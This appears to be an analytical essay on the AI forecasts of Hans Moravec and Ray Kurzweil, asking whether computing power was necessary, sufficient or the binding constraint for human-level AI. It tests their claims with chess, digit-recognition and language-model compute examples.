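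By 1998 the threshold had risen again, to 100 million MIPS. In his paper of that year, Moravec turned his binding-constraint claim into a testable regularity, that AI performance "tends to improve at the same pace" as researchers get faster hardware. He illustrated it with vision tasks of increasing difficulty. A program could follow a white line at 1 MIPS and a road at 100 MIPS, and 10,000 MIPS would be enough to find objects in clutter. His evidence for the last figure was that programs on 10 MIPS machines had done the job in about an hour, the kind of slow demonstration McCarthy had asked for in 1976. A 10,000 MIPS computer would need under four seconds for the same work, so Moravec could now show that, for this task at least, only speed was missing.

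He also explained how more compute changes which methods work. At 1 MIPS, the best programs were hand-crafted. At 100 MIPS, they weighed so many possibilities that learning programs set their parameters better than people could. He had no data beyond 10,000 MIPS because "research careers are too short" for the experiments.

Moravec (1998) stated the thesis in *Power and Presence*, a summary of a chapter from his book *Robot*: "The arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing power." This implies that compute was the binding constraint in 1998 and would remain so until the machines arrived.

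Even so, Moravec treated cheap hardware as sufficient for human-level intelligence only after a delay of about twenty years. In the 1998 paper, he predicted that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030 and that machines would overtake people at the hardest skills "within another half century", or by about 2048. In *Rise of the Robots*, published in *Scientific American* the following year, he expected robots with brains of that speed to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

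Moravec (2009) lengthened the hardware forecast in *Rise of the Robots*, the version of the article that the magazine republished in a special report on robots. In the passage Grace quotes, he wrote that cost reductions had "abated" since 1990, that a home computer ran at about 10,000 MIPS, and that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years. The remaining factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings, so he was now assuming one every 18 to 27 months instead of every 12. Grace found no evidence of the slowdown and thought that prices in 2015 were in line with his original graph. His date for robots surpassing people barely changed, as he still expected it "well before 2050". If he had calculated that date by adding a fixed delay to the hardware date, it would also have moved by about a decade.

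| Written | Operations per second | Price of the machine | Hardware expected | Human-level AI expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–78 | about 10^12 | $1 million | 1986 | perhaps the 1980s |
| 1988 | 10^13 | $10 million | before 2010 | no date at this price |
| 1988 | 10^13 | $1,000 | by 2030 | about 2028 |
| 1998–99 | 10^14 | $1,000 | before 2030 | about 2050 |
| 2009 | 10^14 | a home computer | about 2029 to 2039 | well before 2050 |

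### "The pacing factor for AI"

Moravec was most careful in the 1998 peer commentary, where readers pressed him on what he meant. The economist Robin Hanson asked whether AI would advance faster if somebody dismissed most of its researchers and gave the rest supercomputers. Moravec replied that handing the equipment of 99% of AI sites to the other 1% would give each of those sites a hundred times the computing power. He estimated that this would put them about seven years ahead, but thought the political fallout would probably cut funding by 90%. Hanson answered that by this logic the cut would still be worth it, since each surviving researcher would have about ten times as much computing power as before, and asked whether Moravec would endorse that.

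Moravec was sure that other bottlenecks would emerge if somebody gave a few researchers "100 Teraops" overnight. But "under current circumstances" he thought computer power was "the pacing factor for AI".

A hundred teraops is 10^14 operations per second, which was Moravec's estimate for the brain. He was therefore conceding that researchers who suddenly had that much computing power would still not have human-level AI. This means he no longer held that computing power would be immediately sufficient. He also gave up the brute-force claim of 1976, unless the "most AI problems" he meant then did not include human-level AI. The words "under current circumstances" limit the rest of the claim to the late 1990s, which makes it much more modest than the sentence from *Power and Presence*.

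Moravec thought the lucky researchers would lack experience. He assumed that people could develop AI through a "feasible (but non-zero!)" amount of trial and error, because evolution had produced intelligence in no more than about 10^18 survival experiments, failures included. A thousand engineers each running one trial a second, day and night for twenty years, would complete about 6 × 10^11, over a million times fewer. The argument therefore works only if an engineer's trial yields far more information than an animal's death does. Moravec believed that it did, and added that engineers could cheat by "peeking at the biological answers". He may well have been right, but he had no measurement of how much this helped.

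Moravec also named data as a requirement. He told Hanson that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs "Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". Hanson asked whether faster hardware would determine how quickly those terabytes could be gathered. Moravec didn't answer directly, but wrote that bigger AI systems would require much more experimentation and data gathering than anybody had yet managed. He hoped a commercial robot industry would supply this, and expected that industry to outgrow the whole information industry of the day. His forecast therefore depended on the robot industry as well as on hardware.

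### Duch's objection

Wlodzislaw Duch, who worked on computational intelligence in Poland, was surprised that Moravec put so much emphasis on speed. Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, and in Duch's view "not much came out of it". He wrote that speed was "just one necessary condition" and that the other was the proper structure, which included ways of representing complex knowledge, time and space, and a huge store of common sense.

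Moravec replied that scale mattered much more than most AI researchers had thought. He asked whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence when its brain is only a thousand times smaller than ours, and he estimated that computers had been a hundred million times too weak. This supports the claim that computing power is necessary, which Duch had already accepted. To answer the objection, Moravec needed to show that a big enough machine would also acquire the right structure. Brain size alone is a poor guide to whether it would. He wrote in a 1976 essay that killer whales have brains seven times the size of a human's. He thought whales might be highly intelligent, but he conceded that no other species had developed a culture comparable to ours.

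On structure, he again appealed to evolution. Vertebrate brains had reached the human level by small steps, each useful to the animal, so he argued that robots could follow the same path. He pointed to research robots, which couldn't reliably cross a room in the 1980s but were driving across the country by the time he wrote. He called processing power the pacing factor in their improvement too. This is evidence that robots and computers improved together, but it doesn't separate the effect of faster computers from that of the better programs people wrote over the same period.

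Another reader, David Villa, asked why not spend $20 million on a supercomputer for AI straight away. Moravec thought it would cost at least hundreds of millions, and that too few people believed in the project to fund it. He also noted that computing power grew exponentially with time but only in proportion to the money spent. A crash programme might bring AI only a few years sooner, so he was happy to keep "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020". In 1976 he had urged the field to recognise its "desperate need for more computing" and do something about it. In 1998 he still thought a lack of computing power was holding AI back, but he now expected the computer industry to supply more without AI researchers campaigning for it.

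The 2020 date is the boldest sufficiency claim Moravec made after the 1970s. It allows no delay after cheap hardware arrives, and it is nearly thirty years earlier than the date in the paper under discussion. But it was a passing remark in an informal exchange, so it seems fairer to hold him to the dates he published in his articles.

### Fewer researchers, bigger computers

On 28 March 1998 Moravec answered Hanson with a simple model. A researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a basic workstation with full support. In year 1 the workstation runs at 100 MIPS. Full human performance takes 10^8 MIPS, a million times more. The cost of computing halves every year, and at any given time twice the money buys twice the power. A millionfold increase takes about 20 doublings, so a researcher with a basic workstation reaches human performance in year 20. One with a hundred times the budget needs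 6.6 fewer doublings and reaches it in year 14.

Moravec compared four ways of staffing the field. The last column of the table, which he didn't calculate, multiplies the number of researchers by the years they have.

| Researchers | Computing for each, per year | Year of full AI | Researcher-years by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | $200,000 | 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | $800,000 | 17 | 2,125 |
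| 10 | $10 million | 14 | 140 |

The field spends $100 million a year on computers in every row, so the total computing power is the same. Spending the dismissed researchers' salaries on computers as well would bring the dates forward by a year at most. Dividing the machines among fewer researchers only lets each one run a bigger program. If the 1,000 researchers could pool their workstations and take turns, ten at a time would have human-scale computers in year 14 without anyone losing a job. Moravec had explained earlier in the exchange why he thought this was impractical to do routinely. He had run learning programs on a few dozen networked machines over holidays, but if anyone controlled a robot that way, the machines' other users would soon complain.

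Each of the three claims comes from a different assumption in the model. The necessity claim is that researchers "won't succeed" until their computers reach 10^8 MIPS, however clever or numerous the researchers are. The sufficiency claim is that full AI arrives in the same year as the hardware, but only if researchers have made all the required discoveries by then. The binding-constraint claim is that giving fewer people bigger computers makes AI arrive sooner, which holds only while the discoveries are ahead of the hardware.

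The outcome depends almost entirely on the condition about discoveries. Ten people would have to do in 140 researcher-years what 1,000 people had 20,000 researcher-years to do. Moravec didn't think they could, because many contributions depend on luck, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". People are therefore the binding constraint in the last row of his table.

Hanson replied the same day that this was only the start of a model. It left out how many trials were needed, what each one cost, and how the number of trials varied with the number of researchers. He said it would be even better to have what economists call a production function, here a formula for the rate of successful trials given the speed of the machines and the number of people using them.

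A crude version shows how much the gap matters. Suppose that the discoveries take W researcher-years in total, however fast the computers are. With N researchers, full AI then arrives in whichever year is later, the year the hardware is ready or the year the discoveries are complete:

arrival year = max(20 − log2(1000/N), W/N).

If W is 5,000, then 1,000 researchers finish their discoveries in year 5 and wait fifteen years for powerful enough computers. Compute is then the binding constraint, and the field should employ fewer people and buy more machines. The best team has about 275 members and reaches full AI in year 18, while a team of 125 would take until year 40. But if W is 20,000, the original 1,000 researchers need all twenty years for their discoveries, and dismissing any of them delays AI. Moravec's assumptions are compatible with either number, so his model illustrates his intuition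 but isn't evidence for it.

The crude version also leaves out Moravec's main argument from 1976, that faster computers speed up discovery. A proper production function would include that effect, which could make compute more valuable than the table suggests. Hanson also warned against the opposite mistake of assuming that extra workers never get in each other's way. If that were true, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of researchers on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Moravec did not supply the missing production function in the commentary.

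### How strongly he held each claim

Later writers have often attributed the strongest version of the thesis to Moravec. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (Gwern, 2026), a list of questions for a journalist who had secured an interview with him, calls it "your compute-determinist thesis". *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (虎嗅网, 2026), the Chinese site Huxiu's July report on a new interview with Moravec, summarises his view as the belief that enough computing power will give rise to intelligence. The brute-force sentence of the 1970s supports that reading, but the exchange with Hanson does not.

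From 1976 to the end of the 1990s, the claim Moravec held most firmly was that computing power was the binding constraint on AI research. He knew the problem from his own work and hedged the claim only when Hanson pushed it to extremes. In effect, he treated sufficient computing power as necessary for the programs people were likely to find, not for every possible program. He insisted that nobody would get far with machines a million times too slow, but in 2000 he allowed that a highly abstract program with humanlike intelligence might run on existing computers. He suspected that finding one could be superhumanly difficult.

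Moravec was least consistent about whether computing power was sufficient. After the 1970s he generally expected human-level AI to follow cheap hardware by up to two decades, through trial and error, large amounts of data and a big robot industry. He was also wrong about the form this AI would take. In 1998 he told Sandberg that designs more specialised than neural networks seemed "much superior for robots". According to 虎嗅网, he said in 2026 that AI was broadly on track and wouldn't take long, but admitted that he had expected modular programs with hand-coded abilities and had not foreseen networks that develop their abilities from data.

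That mistake does limited damage to the forecast, because he assumed people would find some method that worked and never tied the date to a particular one. That assumption also makes the forecast hard to refute before its deadline. In the version he published most consistently, a $1,000 computer reaches 10^14 instructions per second by about 2030 and machines rival people by about 2050, a decade or two before the deadlines in Shulman and Sandberg's reconstruction.

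## What Kurzweil claimed

Kurzweil addressed sufficiency more plainly than Moravec did. In his 2001 essay, he wrote that hardware with the brain's capacity was "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level ability, which he took to include musical talent, moving through the world and responding suitably to emotion, as well as reasoning. He argued that even a computer as powerful as a nation of brains would not automatically think like a person, because it would still need what he called the software of intelligence.

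He said the same in his books. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he listed three resources an intelligent machine needs: the right formulas, knowledge and computation. These correspond closely to methods, data and compute. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he repeated that hardware was necessary but not sufficient and added that understanding the software was "even more critical", as AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* records.

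Kurzweil asserted that computing power was necessary but didn't really argue for it, and some of his own evidence counts against it. He described his estimate of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second as conservatively high. A high estimate is suitable for predicting when computers will certainly be fast enough, but it can't also be the minimum needed. In the same essay, he repeated a suggestion by Moravec and others that efficient simulations of brain regions need about 1,000 times less computation than the neurons they replace could in theory perform. His example was a working model by the engineer Lloyd Watts of part of the human auditory system, which could locate and identify sounds in real time. He used Watts's work again in *One Half an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier published by Edge, to show that programs can reproduce what clusters of neurons do without modelling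 each cell.

If that saving applied to the whole brain, 2 × 10^13 calculations per second would be enough. On Kurzweil's curve, $1,000 would buy that much computing power in 2014 instead of 2023. A human-level program that efficient would refute the necessity claim, and Kurzweil expected something close to it.

### Copying the software from the brain

Kurzweil described two ways to get the software. One was to train large neural networks, combined with other methods, to understand language. He expected computers to be reading on their own by the 2010s, after which people could have them read all the world's literature. This is close to how engineers build large language models, the neural networks trained on vast amounts of text that now dominate AI. But he gave the idea only a paragraph, and thought the "most compelling scenario" was the other way, which was to reverse engineer the brain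 by studying it to work out its design.

Researchers would begin by scanning the brain. They could already freeze a dead brain, slice it very thinly and record every neuron, every connection and the chemicals at each connection, but the process was far too slow. By about 2030, billions of robots the size of blood cells would travel through the capillaries of a living brain and record it from inside. Researchers would then work out what each of the brain's several hundred specialised regions computes, improve on its method where they could, and run the result on electronic circuits millions of times faster than neurons.

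He thought this was manageable because the brain is repetitive. By his estimate, a full record of one brain would take up thousands of trillions of bytes. The genome, which carries the instructions for growing a brain, holds only about a billion bytes, and most of those are redundant. He put the brain's initial design at about 100 million bytes, roughly the size of Microsoft Word.

This makes it plausible that a fairly compact design exists, but a short design isn't necessarily easy to find. A 32-byte encryption key is far shorter than any genome, and nobody can find one by guessing. Kurzweil also estimated that experience multiplies the brain's complexity by more than ten million. On that estimate, engineers who copied the design perfectly would still have to supply nearly all of an adult brain's contents through training.

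The timetable relied on what Kurzweil called the law of accelerating returns, his claim that technologies improve exponentially because each generation of tools helps people build the next. In the 2005 book, he wrote that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year and that databases of brain scans and models were growing about as fast. He expected working models of brain regions to follow soon after the data.

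Kurzweil could calculate a date for the hardware because he had a starting speed, a target and a doubling time, but for software he had only some doubling times. Nobody knew how much neuroscientists needed to understand about the brain, or how much of that they already understood. Scanner resolution could double every year while the number of brain regions that anyone understands hardly changes. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil conceded to his critics that software improves more slowly than hardware, but insisted that it too is accelerating. AI Impacts noted that he never measured software's progress in years or compared it with hardware's, so a reader can't tell whether the software would be ready in time.

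Kurzweil's timeline also leaves little or no time between the scans and the human-level AI they were supposed to make possible. He expected the scanning robots, which he considered the most practical way to capture every important detail, around 2030. He expected the AI by then too. He could still answer that cruder scans might be enough.

### Ten years for the software

In 1999 Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain in 2019 and a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed this test in 1950. Judges hold typed conversations with a machine and with people, and the machine passes if they can't tell which is which. In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that the hardware would be ready around 2020 and that the software would take about a decade longer.

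This prediction has the form of a delayed sufficiency claim, and it is unusually testable because it specifies a threshold, a price and a deadline. Moravec expected better hardware to produce much of the progress by speeding up trial and error, whereas Kurzweil expected the methods to come mainly from neuroscience, which needs microscopes, scanners and experiments as well as computers. Kurzweil also thought that more computing power would speed up the scanning projects. But if brain science had stalled while computers kept getting cheaper, his main argument would have given no reason to expect human-level AI by 2029.

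Kurzweil seems to have thought that two trends would together be sufficient for human-level AI, and to have been confident of both. If human-level AI arrives by 2029 without much help from brain science, he will have been right about the date but wrong about how people would achieve it.

He was less careful with his most famous date, 2045. That was when he expected the Singularity, a period of technological change so fast that it would rupture human history. In AI Impacts' reconstruction of his calculation, $1,000 would buy 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s. If the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, it would add 10^26 calculations per second each year, about as much as all living human brains perform. By the mid-2040s, that yearly addition would be a billion times greater.

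This calculation leaves out software. That is consistent with his other views if the software is ready by 2029, but a long delay in software would presumably postpone the Singularity too, and he made no allowance for one. AI Impacts also found it unclear why a billionfold advantage should mark the Singularity, since matching all of humanity's brains every year would already be quite disruptive.

The ten-year lag partly reflects his choice of a $1,000 machine. In 2001 he expected supercomputers to match the brain by 2010. A laboratory with one would have had enough hardware nine years before the $1,000 machine of the 1999 forecast, and would then have waited 19 years for the software. This suggests that his date for human-level AI depended mostly on how fast he expected brain science to advance, and rather little on when computers became cheap.

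He also gave several dates for the $1,000 machine:

| Where he gave the date | Calculations per second | Date | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 book | 2 × 10^16 | 2019 | Price-performance doubles about once a year |
| 2001 essay, growth model | 2 × 10^16 | 2023 | A curve fitted to past prices, with brain-like calculations at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones |
| 2001 essay, main text | 2 × 10^16 | around 2020 | He restates his earlier forecast |
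| 2005 book, chart | 10^16 | 2025 | Ordinary personal computers |
| 2005 book, conclusion | 10^16 | around 2020 | Specialised chips and other people's idle computers |

In 2005 he halved the threshold, which should have brought the hardware forward by about a year. His date for ordinary personal computers was nonetheless 2025, two years later than the 2001 model's. He got back to 2020 by adding two shortcuts. Specialised chips could raise price-performance a thousandfold, which he thought would save eight years, and using idle machines on the internet could add another factor of 100 to 1,000. The chips alone would move the date to 2017, so 2020 looks like a rounded judgement rather than a calculated result. The idle machines shouldn't really count towards what $1,000 buys, since somebody else has paid for them.

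### Allen's objection and Kurzweil's reply

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves attacked the software half of the forecast in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), an article in *MIT Technology Review*. They pointed out that the law of accelerating returns extrapolates from past progress and is not a physical law, and that such laws "will work until they don't". They also argued that running existing software faster would not be enough and that people would have to write much smarter programs. That would require "a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition", which scientists had barely begun to develop.

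They also argued that a "complexity brake" would keep this understanding from accelerating. The more closely neuroscientists look at the brain, the more variation they find, so each advance reveals further work. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their conclusion that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more".

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists three possible sources of software in Allen's argument: a scientific understanding of the brain, a copy of one, or something equivalent built from scratch. Allen thought all three unlikely by 2045. In his view, scientific understanding advances irregularly, through unpredictable discoveries such as the brain's ability to rewire itself. Copying a brain would not work from a scan alone, because a scan doesn't show how the parts behave. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes Allen's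 comparison with a bird, whose flight could not be simulated from a complete anatomical diagram alone. Building an equivalent from scratch also seemed unlikely because AI research did not appear to be close to human level or improving exponentially.

In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen appeared not to have read the 2005 book, since Allen cited only the 2001 essay. He then compared his law with thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule in a gas, but the behaviour of the whole gas is highly predictable. He thought that individual technology projects were similarly unpredictable, while overall price-performance followed a smooth path. He also argued that when one technology reaches its limits, as vacuum tubes did, the pressure to find a replacement grows.

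That is a reasonable defence of the computing trend, although Kurzweil had no way to derive the trend as physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the motion of its molecules. The defence is much weaker for brain science. Kurzweil had a century of figures on the price of computing, but nobody had a measure of how well people understood the brain, so there was no smooth trend to extend. AI Impacts concluded that Allen's case was also too qualitative to settle the matter, and that settling it would require comparable measures of progress in neuroscience and AI.

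Kurzweil returned to the genome to answer Allen's claim that every neural structure is unique. He said this was impossible, because the brain's design can't contain more information than the genome that specifies it. He thought tens of millions of bytes of design could produce 100 trillion connections because the cortex repeats something like a billion similar pattern-recognising units. He admitted that getting from genome to brain "is not straightforward". His argument answers the claim that every circuit has its own design, but it leaves the complexity brake largely intact, because neuroscientists can't read the design directly and have to work backwards from the tissue.

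Allen's weakest premise was that people must understand cognition before they can build capable software. A trained neural network can do a task that nobody knows how to program, and Allen gave little reason to think such methods would stop short of human level. Kurzweil came close to making this point when he wrote that much of AI "has progressed without significant insight" into how the brain does similar things. He described biological inspiration as a way to speed up the work. This was a considerable retreat from copying the brain's design, although he presented it as a correction of Allen's misreading.

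### What the growth equations cover

Allen and Kurzweil argued about whether the law of accelerating returns would continue to hold. Even if it did, the mathematics that Kurzweil gave for it concerns only computers. In the 2001 essay, he starts from two assumptions:

V = C1 × W

W = C2 × ∫ V dt

V is price-performance. W is "world knowledge", which Kurzweil restricts to knowledge of how to design and build computers. C1 and C2 are constants. In the first equation, price-performance rises in proportion to this knowledge. In the second, knowledge is the accumulated sum of all past computing power, because engineers use existing computers to design new ones.

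Together, they imply that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its current level, dW/dt = C1 × C2 × W. If engineers begin with some knowledge, both W and V grow exponentially and double every ln 2/(C1 × C2) years.

Kurzweil's data showed faster growth than that. Price-performance had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, and was doubling every year by the end of it. He therefore added spending on computation, N, which itself grows exponentially at some rate g, and let knowledge accumulate in proportion to N × V. The growth rate of V then rises along with spending:

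V = V0 × exp[(k/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)],

where V0 is the starting value, k is the initial growth rate and t is the time in years. This is a double exponential, an exponential curve whose growth rate also increases exponentially. The solution that Kurzweil printed is slightly different, with an exponent that grows only as the square of time, so it isn't the double exponential he called it. The slip doesn't affect his dates, because he took them from a curve fitted to historical prices:

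calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

This curve is a true double exponential and may describe past prices well enough, but his equations don't explain them. The curve's growth rate in 2000 is 3.4 times its rate in 1900. In his model, the growth rate is proportional to the world's spending on computation, so spending should also have risen only 3.4-fold. The century began with a few punched-card machines and ended with computers in most offices, so the real increase must have been far larger.

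None of the equations has a term for what AI can do. In the notation A = f(C, M, D), they describe how cheaply people can buy C, but leave out M, D and the function that turns all three into ability. The equations could all hold even if AI had not improved since 1960, or if somebody had written a human-level program for a 1980 desktop computer, so they don't imply that computing power is sufficient or necessary. They also don't imply that it is the binding constraint, because they don't describe how much AI would gain from a faster machine. Kurzweil based those claims on his estimate of the brain's computing power and his expectations for neuroscience, which he never put into equations.

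### How he told it in 2024

In a conference talk, *The Last 6 Decades of AI* (2024), Kurzweil gave a simpler account of how he had arrived at 2029 as the date for artificial general intelligence (AGI). He had assumed that the trend in his price-performance chart would continue, and "figured we'd need about a trillion calculations per second". He repeated this on American radio, in Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), and added that he had used the chart for most of his predictions.

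A trillion calculations per second is 20,000 times less than the 2 × 10^16 Kurzweil published in 1999. He may have meant a trillion per dollar, because the chart shows what one dollar buys. A $1,000 machine would then manage 10^15, still 20 times less than the 1999 figure. Neither version leads to 2029, because on the curve he published in 2001, $1,000 buys a trillion calculations per second in 2009 and 10^15 in 2019. Getting from 2019 to 2029 requires the decade for software, which he didn't mention in either explanation.

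On the radio, Kurzweil said computing had grown 75 quadrillionfold since 1939, but the two speeds he quoted with that figure imply about 19 quadrillionfold, so not too much should be read into numbers he gave aloud. Still, leaving out the software turns a forecast based on two trends into one based on hardware alone, which is closer to the sufficiency claim he had denied in 2001.

He also used the chart to explain the arrival of large language models. In the talk, he said the growth in computing is "why we didn't have large language models in 1939 or even three years ago". This is obviously true for 1939 but a weak explanation for 2021, and he immediately added that such models did exist then but didn't work very well. In his book of the same year he put the doubling time at about sixteen months, so a dollar bought less than five times as much computing in 2024 as in 2021. Developers could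 also have spent more money, used more data or improved their methods, and a chart of prices can't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of cheaper computing.

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil credits AI's recent breakthroughs to "algorithmic innovations and the emergence of big data", and says cheaper computing underlies both. In a later chapter, he writes that researchers largely ignored neural networks until the mid-2010s, "when hardware advances finally unlocked their latent potential". Before then, networks with many layers needed more computing power and training data than was practical. He calculates that the price-performance of computing improved about 2.8 billion-fold between 1969 and 2016. He compares neural networks to Leonardo da Vinci's flying machines, which were sound ideas but impractical until lighter and stronger materials existed.

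Kurzweil claims that compute was the binding constraint on neural networks for more than four decades, and that a lack of data was nearly as limiting. He doesn't extend this claim to every kind of AI. The General Problem Solver, a 1959 program that searched for proofs, also lacked speed. A proof of twenty steps with ten choices at each has 10^20 possibilities, and a computer of that year, at 100,000 operations a second, would have needed about 32 million years to spend one operation on each. But he blames a different problem for the limits of expert systems, programs that followed hundreds of rules written by specialists. When programmers corrected one rule, the change could cause errors elsewhere, because 100 rules can combine in more than 10^30 ways, and a faster computer would not have prevented those errors.

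Even Kurzweil's own history of neural networks includes obstacles other than hardware. In 1964 Frank Rosenblatt, who had built an early single-layer network called the Perceptron, told Kurzweil that adding more layers would overcome its weaknesses, but he died in 1971 without having tried it. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book proving that single-layer networks could not solve certain problems, and Kurzweil writes that this ended most of the funding for the field. Near the end of his life, Minsky told Kurzweil that he regretted the book's influence. So for part of the delay that Kurzweil attributes to hardware, few people had the money to find out what neural networks could do on existing computers.

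## Was the predicted computing power necessary?

McCarthy believed that the computers of the 1970s could have run a human-level program if somebody had known how to write it. Nobody has produced such a program, so his claim is untested, but researchers can examine it indirectly by taking a narrower task that was originally done on a huge computer and finding the slowest machine that can do it with today's best methods. If that machine is only a few times slower than the original, the task needed about that much computing power, but if it is ten thousand times slower, the original builders were mostly using speed to make up for poor methods.

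The answer may differ for running the program, training it and discovering how to build it.

### Chess on a 1994 desktop

Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. He rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS. He attributed the rise of chess machines to the top partly to a handful of good ideas and some stored knowledge, but mostly to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences they could explore.

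Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, tested how much of that speed a modern program needs. Stockfish 8, a free chess program from 2016 that doesn't use a neural network, played about 10,000 games against older programs and against copies of itself that were slowed by limiting how many positions they could examine. Hippke used the results to rate each version on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players. Kasparov's rating was about 2,850. Hippke then used old benchmark results to convert positions examined into MIPS.

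Stockfish still played at Kasparov's level at 68 MIPS, with roughly 44,000 times less computing power than Deep Blue. The 486DX4-100, a desktop processor that went on sale in 1994, three years before Deep Blue won, ran at about 70 MIPS. Hippke thought the conversion to MIPS might be off by 20%, and certainly by less than 50%, which hardly affects so large a difference. Hippke's figure for the gain from better methods is smaller, at two to three orders of magnitude, because it compares Stockfish with the best desktop programs of each year, not with Deep Blue.

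Nearly all of the saving comes from Stockfish examining fewer positions, as it spends much less effort on lines of play that lead nowhere. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, while Stockfish examines about 6,200 on a 75 MHz Pentium, which is roughly as fast as the 486. At 68 MIPS, that is about 11,000 instructions per position, not far below the 16,000 that Moravec assumed for the programs of his day.

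The experiment has some weaknesses, but they seem unlikely to close a gap of 44,000. Hippke simulated the slow machines and kept the memory constant at 1 gigabyte, which Hippke acknowledged in a comment was almost unheard of on a 486. A chess program uses memory to store positions it has already examined, so a real 486 would have played somewhat worse. The ratings also come from games between programs, not against people.

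With this result, chess no longer supports Moravec's brain estimate. Applied to a 68 MIPS machine, his reasoning would imply that Kasparov used less than a millionth of his brainpower for chess, rather than a thirtieth. It is more natural to conclude that a chess machine's speed is very weak evidence of a brain's speed.

Neural networks lose more playing strength on slow machines. Hippke also tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that learns by playing against itself and judges positions with a neural network. On a 200 MHz Pentium it reached a rating of about 3,000, higher than any human player's, but Stockfish needed only half as much compute to reach that rating. The largest versions of Leela's network might not run on an old computer. Leela also learned to play on modern hardware, so the Pentium result shows only the computing power needed to run it, not to train it.

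### Reading digits and writing stories

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a small neural network to read handwritten digits from American postcodes. It had 9,760 weights and went through its 7,291 tiny training images 23 times. Training took three days on a Sun workstation. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network and trained it on a laptop in 90 seconds, using similar images from a later collection because the originals were lost.

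Karpathy's copy of the network misread 82 of 2,007 test digits. He then tried to improve it with techniques researchers had developed in the intervening 33 years. He changed the way the program measured its errors, used a newer training algorithm, shifted the images slightly to create extra examples, and switched off random units during training so that the network couldn't rely too heavily on any of them. Together, these changes reduced the number of misread digits to 32. The improved network takes no more compute to run than the old one, although training it would have taken the Sun workstation nearly twelve days instead of three.

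At that point Karpathy largely ran out of ideas that helped. He concluded that going much further in 1989 would have required a larger network, and so a larger computer. Using 50,000 digits with no change of method also cut the error rate, from 4.1% to 2.7%. But he went through the larger set 100 times, showing the network 30 times as many images as LeCun did, and the Sun would have needed about three months for that. Modern methods removed 60% of the errors here before progress stalled, whereas in chess they made up for a factor of tens of thousands in computing power.

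Language models are closer to what people now mean by AI. For EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* (2024), engineers ran them on a Pentium II computer with 128 megabytes of memory, bought for £118.88. A model with 260,000 weights produced 39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, and one with 15 million weights produced about one a second. Both write very simple stories and can do little else. A model with a billion weights was too big for the memory, so the engineers tested part of it and estimated that the whole model would take 108 seconds per token, or three hours for a hundred-token answer.

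Larger machines of the same period could in principle have run much better models. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, and producing a token takes about two operations per weight, or 3.5 × 10^11 operations. The best supercomputers of 1998 ran at about 3 million MIPS, so they could have produced about eight tokens a second, which is faster than people talk. They could also have had enough memory, since Moravec wrote that they could have a trillion bytes, and GPT-3's weights fit into 350 billion. So a 1998 supercomputer was probably big enough to hold a conversation using GPT-3, if the weights had been available.

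### How long training would have taken

Nobody in 1998 could have produced those weights. Training a network takes about three times as many operations per example as running it. AlexNet, whose win in a 2012 image-recognition contest persuaded most of the field to take up neural networks, needs about 1.4 billion operations to process a picture. Its designers showed it 1.2 million pictures 90 times each, so its training took roughly 5 × 10^17 FLOP. Training GPT-3 took about six operations per weight for each of 300 billion tokens, or 3 × 10^23 FLOP in total.

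The table counts one instruction as one FLOP and assumes that every machine runs at full speed throughout. The third row is for a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Karpathy's nanochat, a free program for training small language models, can train such a model with about 4 × 10^19 FLOP.

| System | Training compute (FLOP) | At 1 MIPS | On a 1998 supercomputer (3 million MIPS) | At Moravec's brain speed (100 million MIPS) |
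|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's digit reader, 1989 | 6 × 10^10 | 18 hours | 0.02 seconds | under a millisecond |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 5 × 10^17 | about 15,000 years | about 2 days | about 80 minutes |
| GPT-2's level, 2026 methods | 4 × 10^19 | 1.3 million years | 5 months | 5 days |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 10 billion years | over 3,000 years | about 100 years |
| Largest runs of 2025 | 10^26 | 3 trillion years | 1 million years | 32,000 years |

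A researcher with a 1 MIPS machine could not have trained AlexNet. By 1998 the fastest computers could have done it in days, fourteen years before anyone did, although an AI researcher might not have been able to get access to one. GPT-3 was out of reach for any machine of the 1990s. Starting a 3,000-year run would have been pointless, because if speeds doubled every year, a computer built ten years later would finish the same job in about three years.

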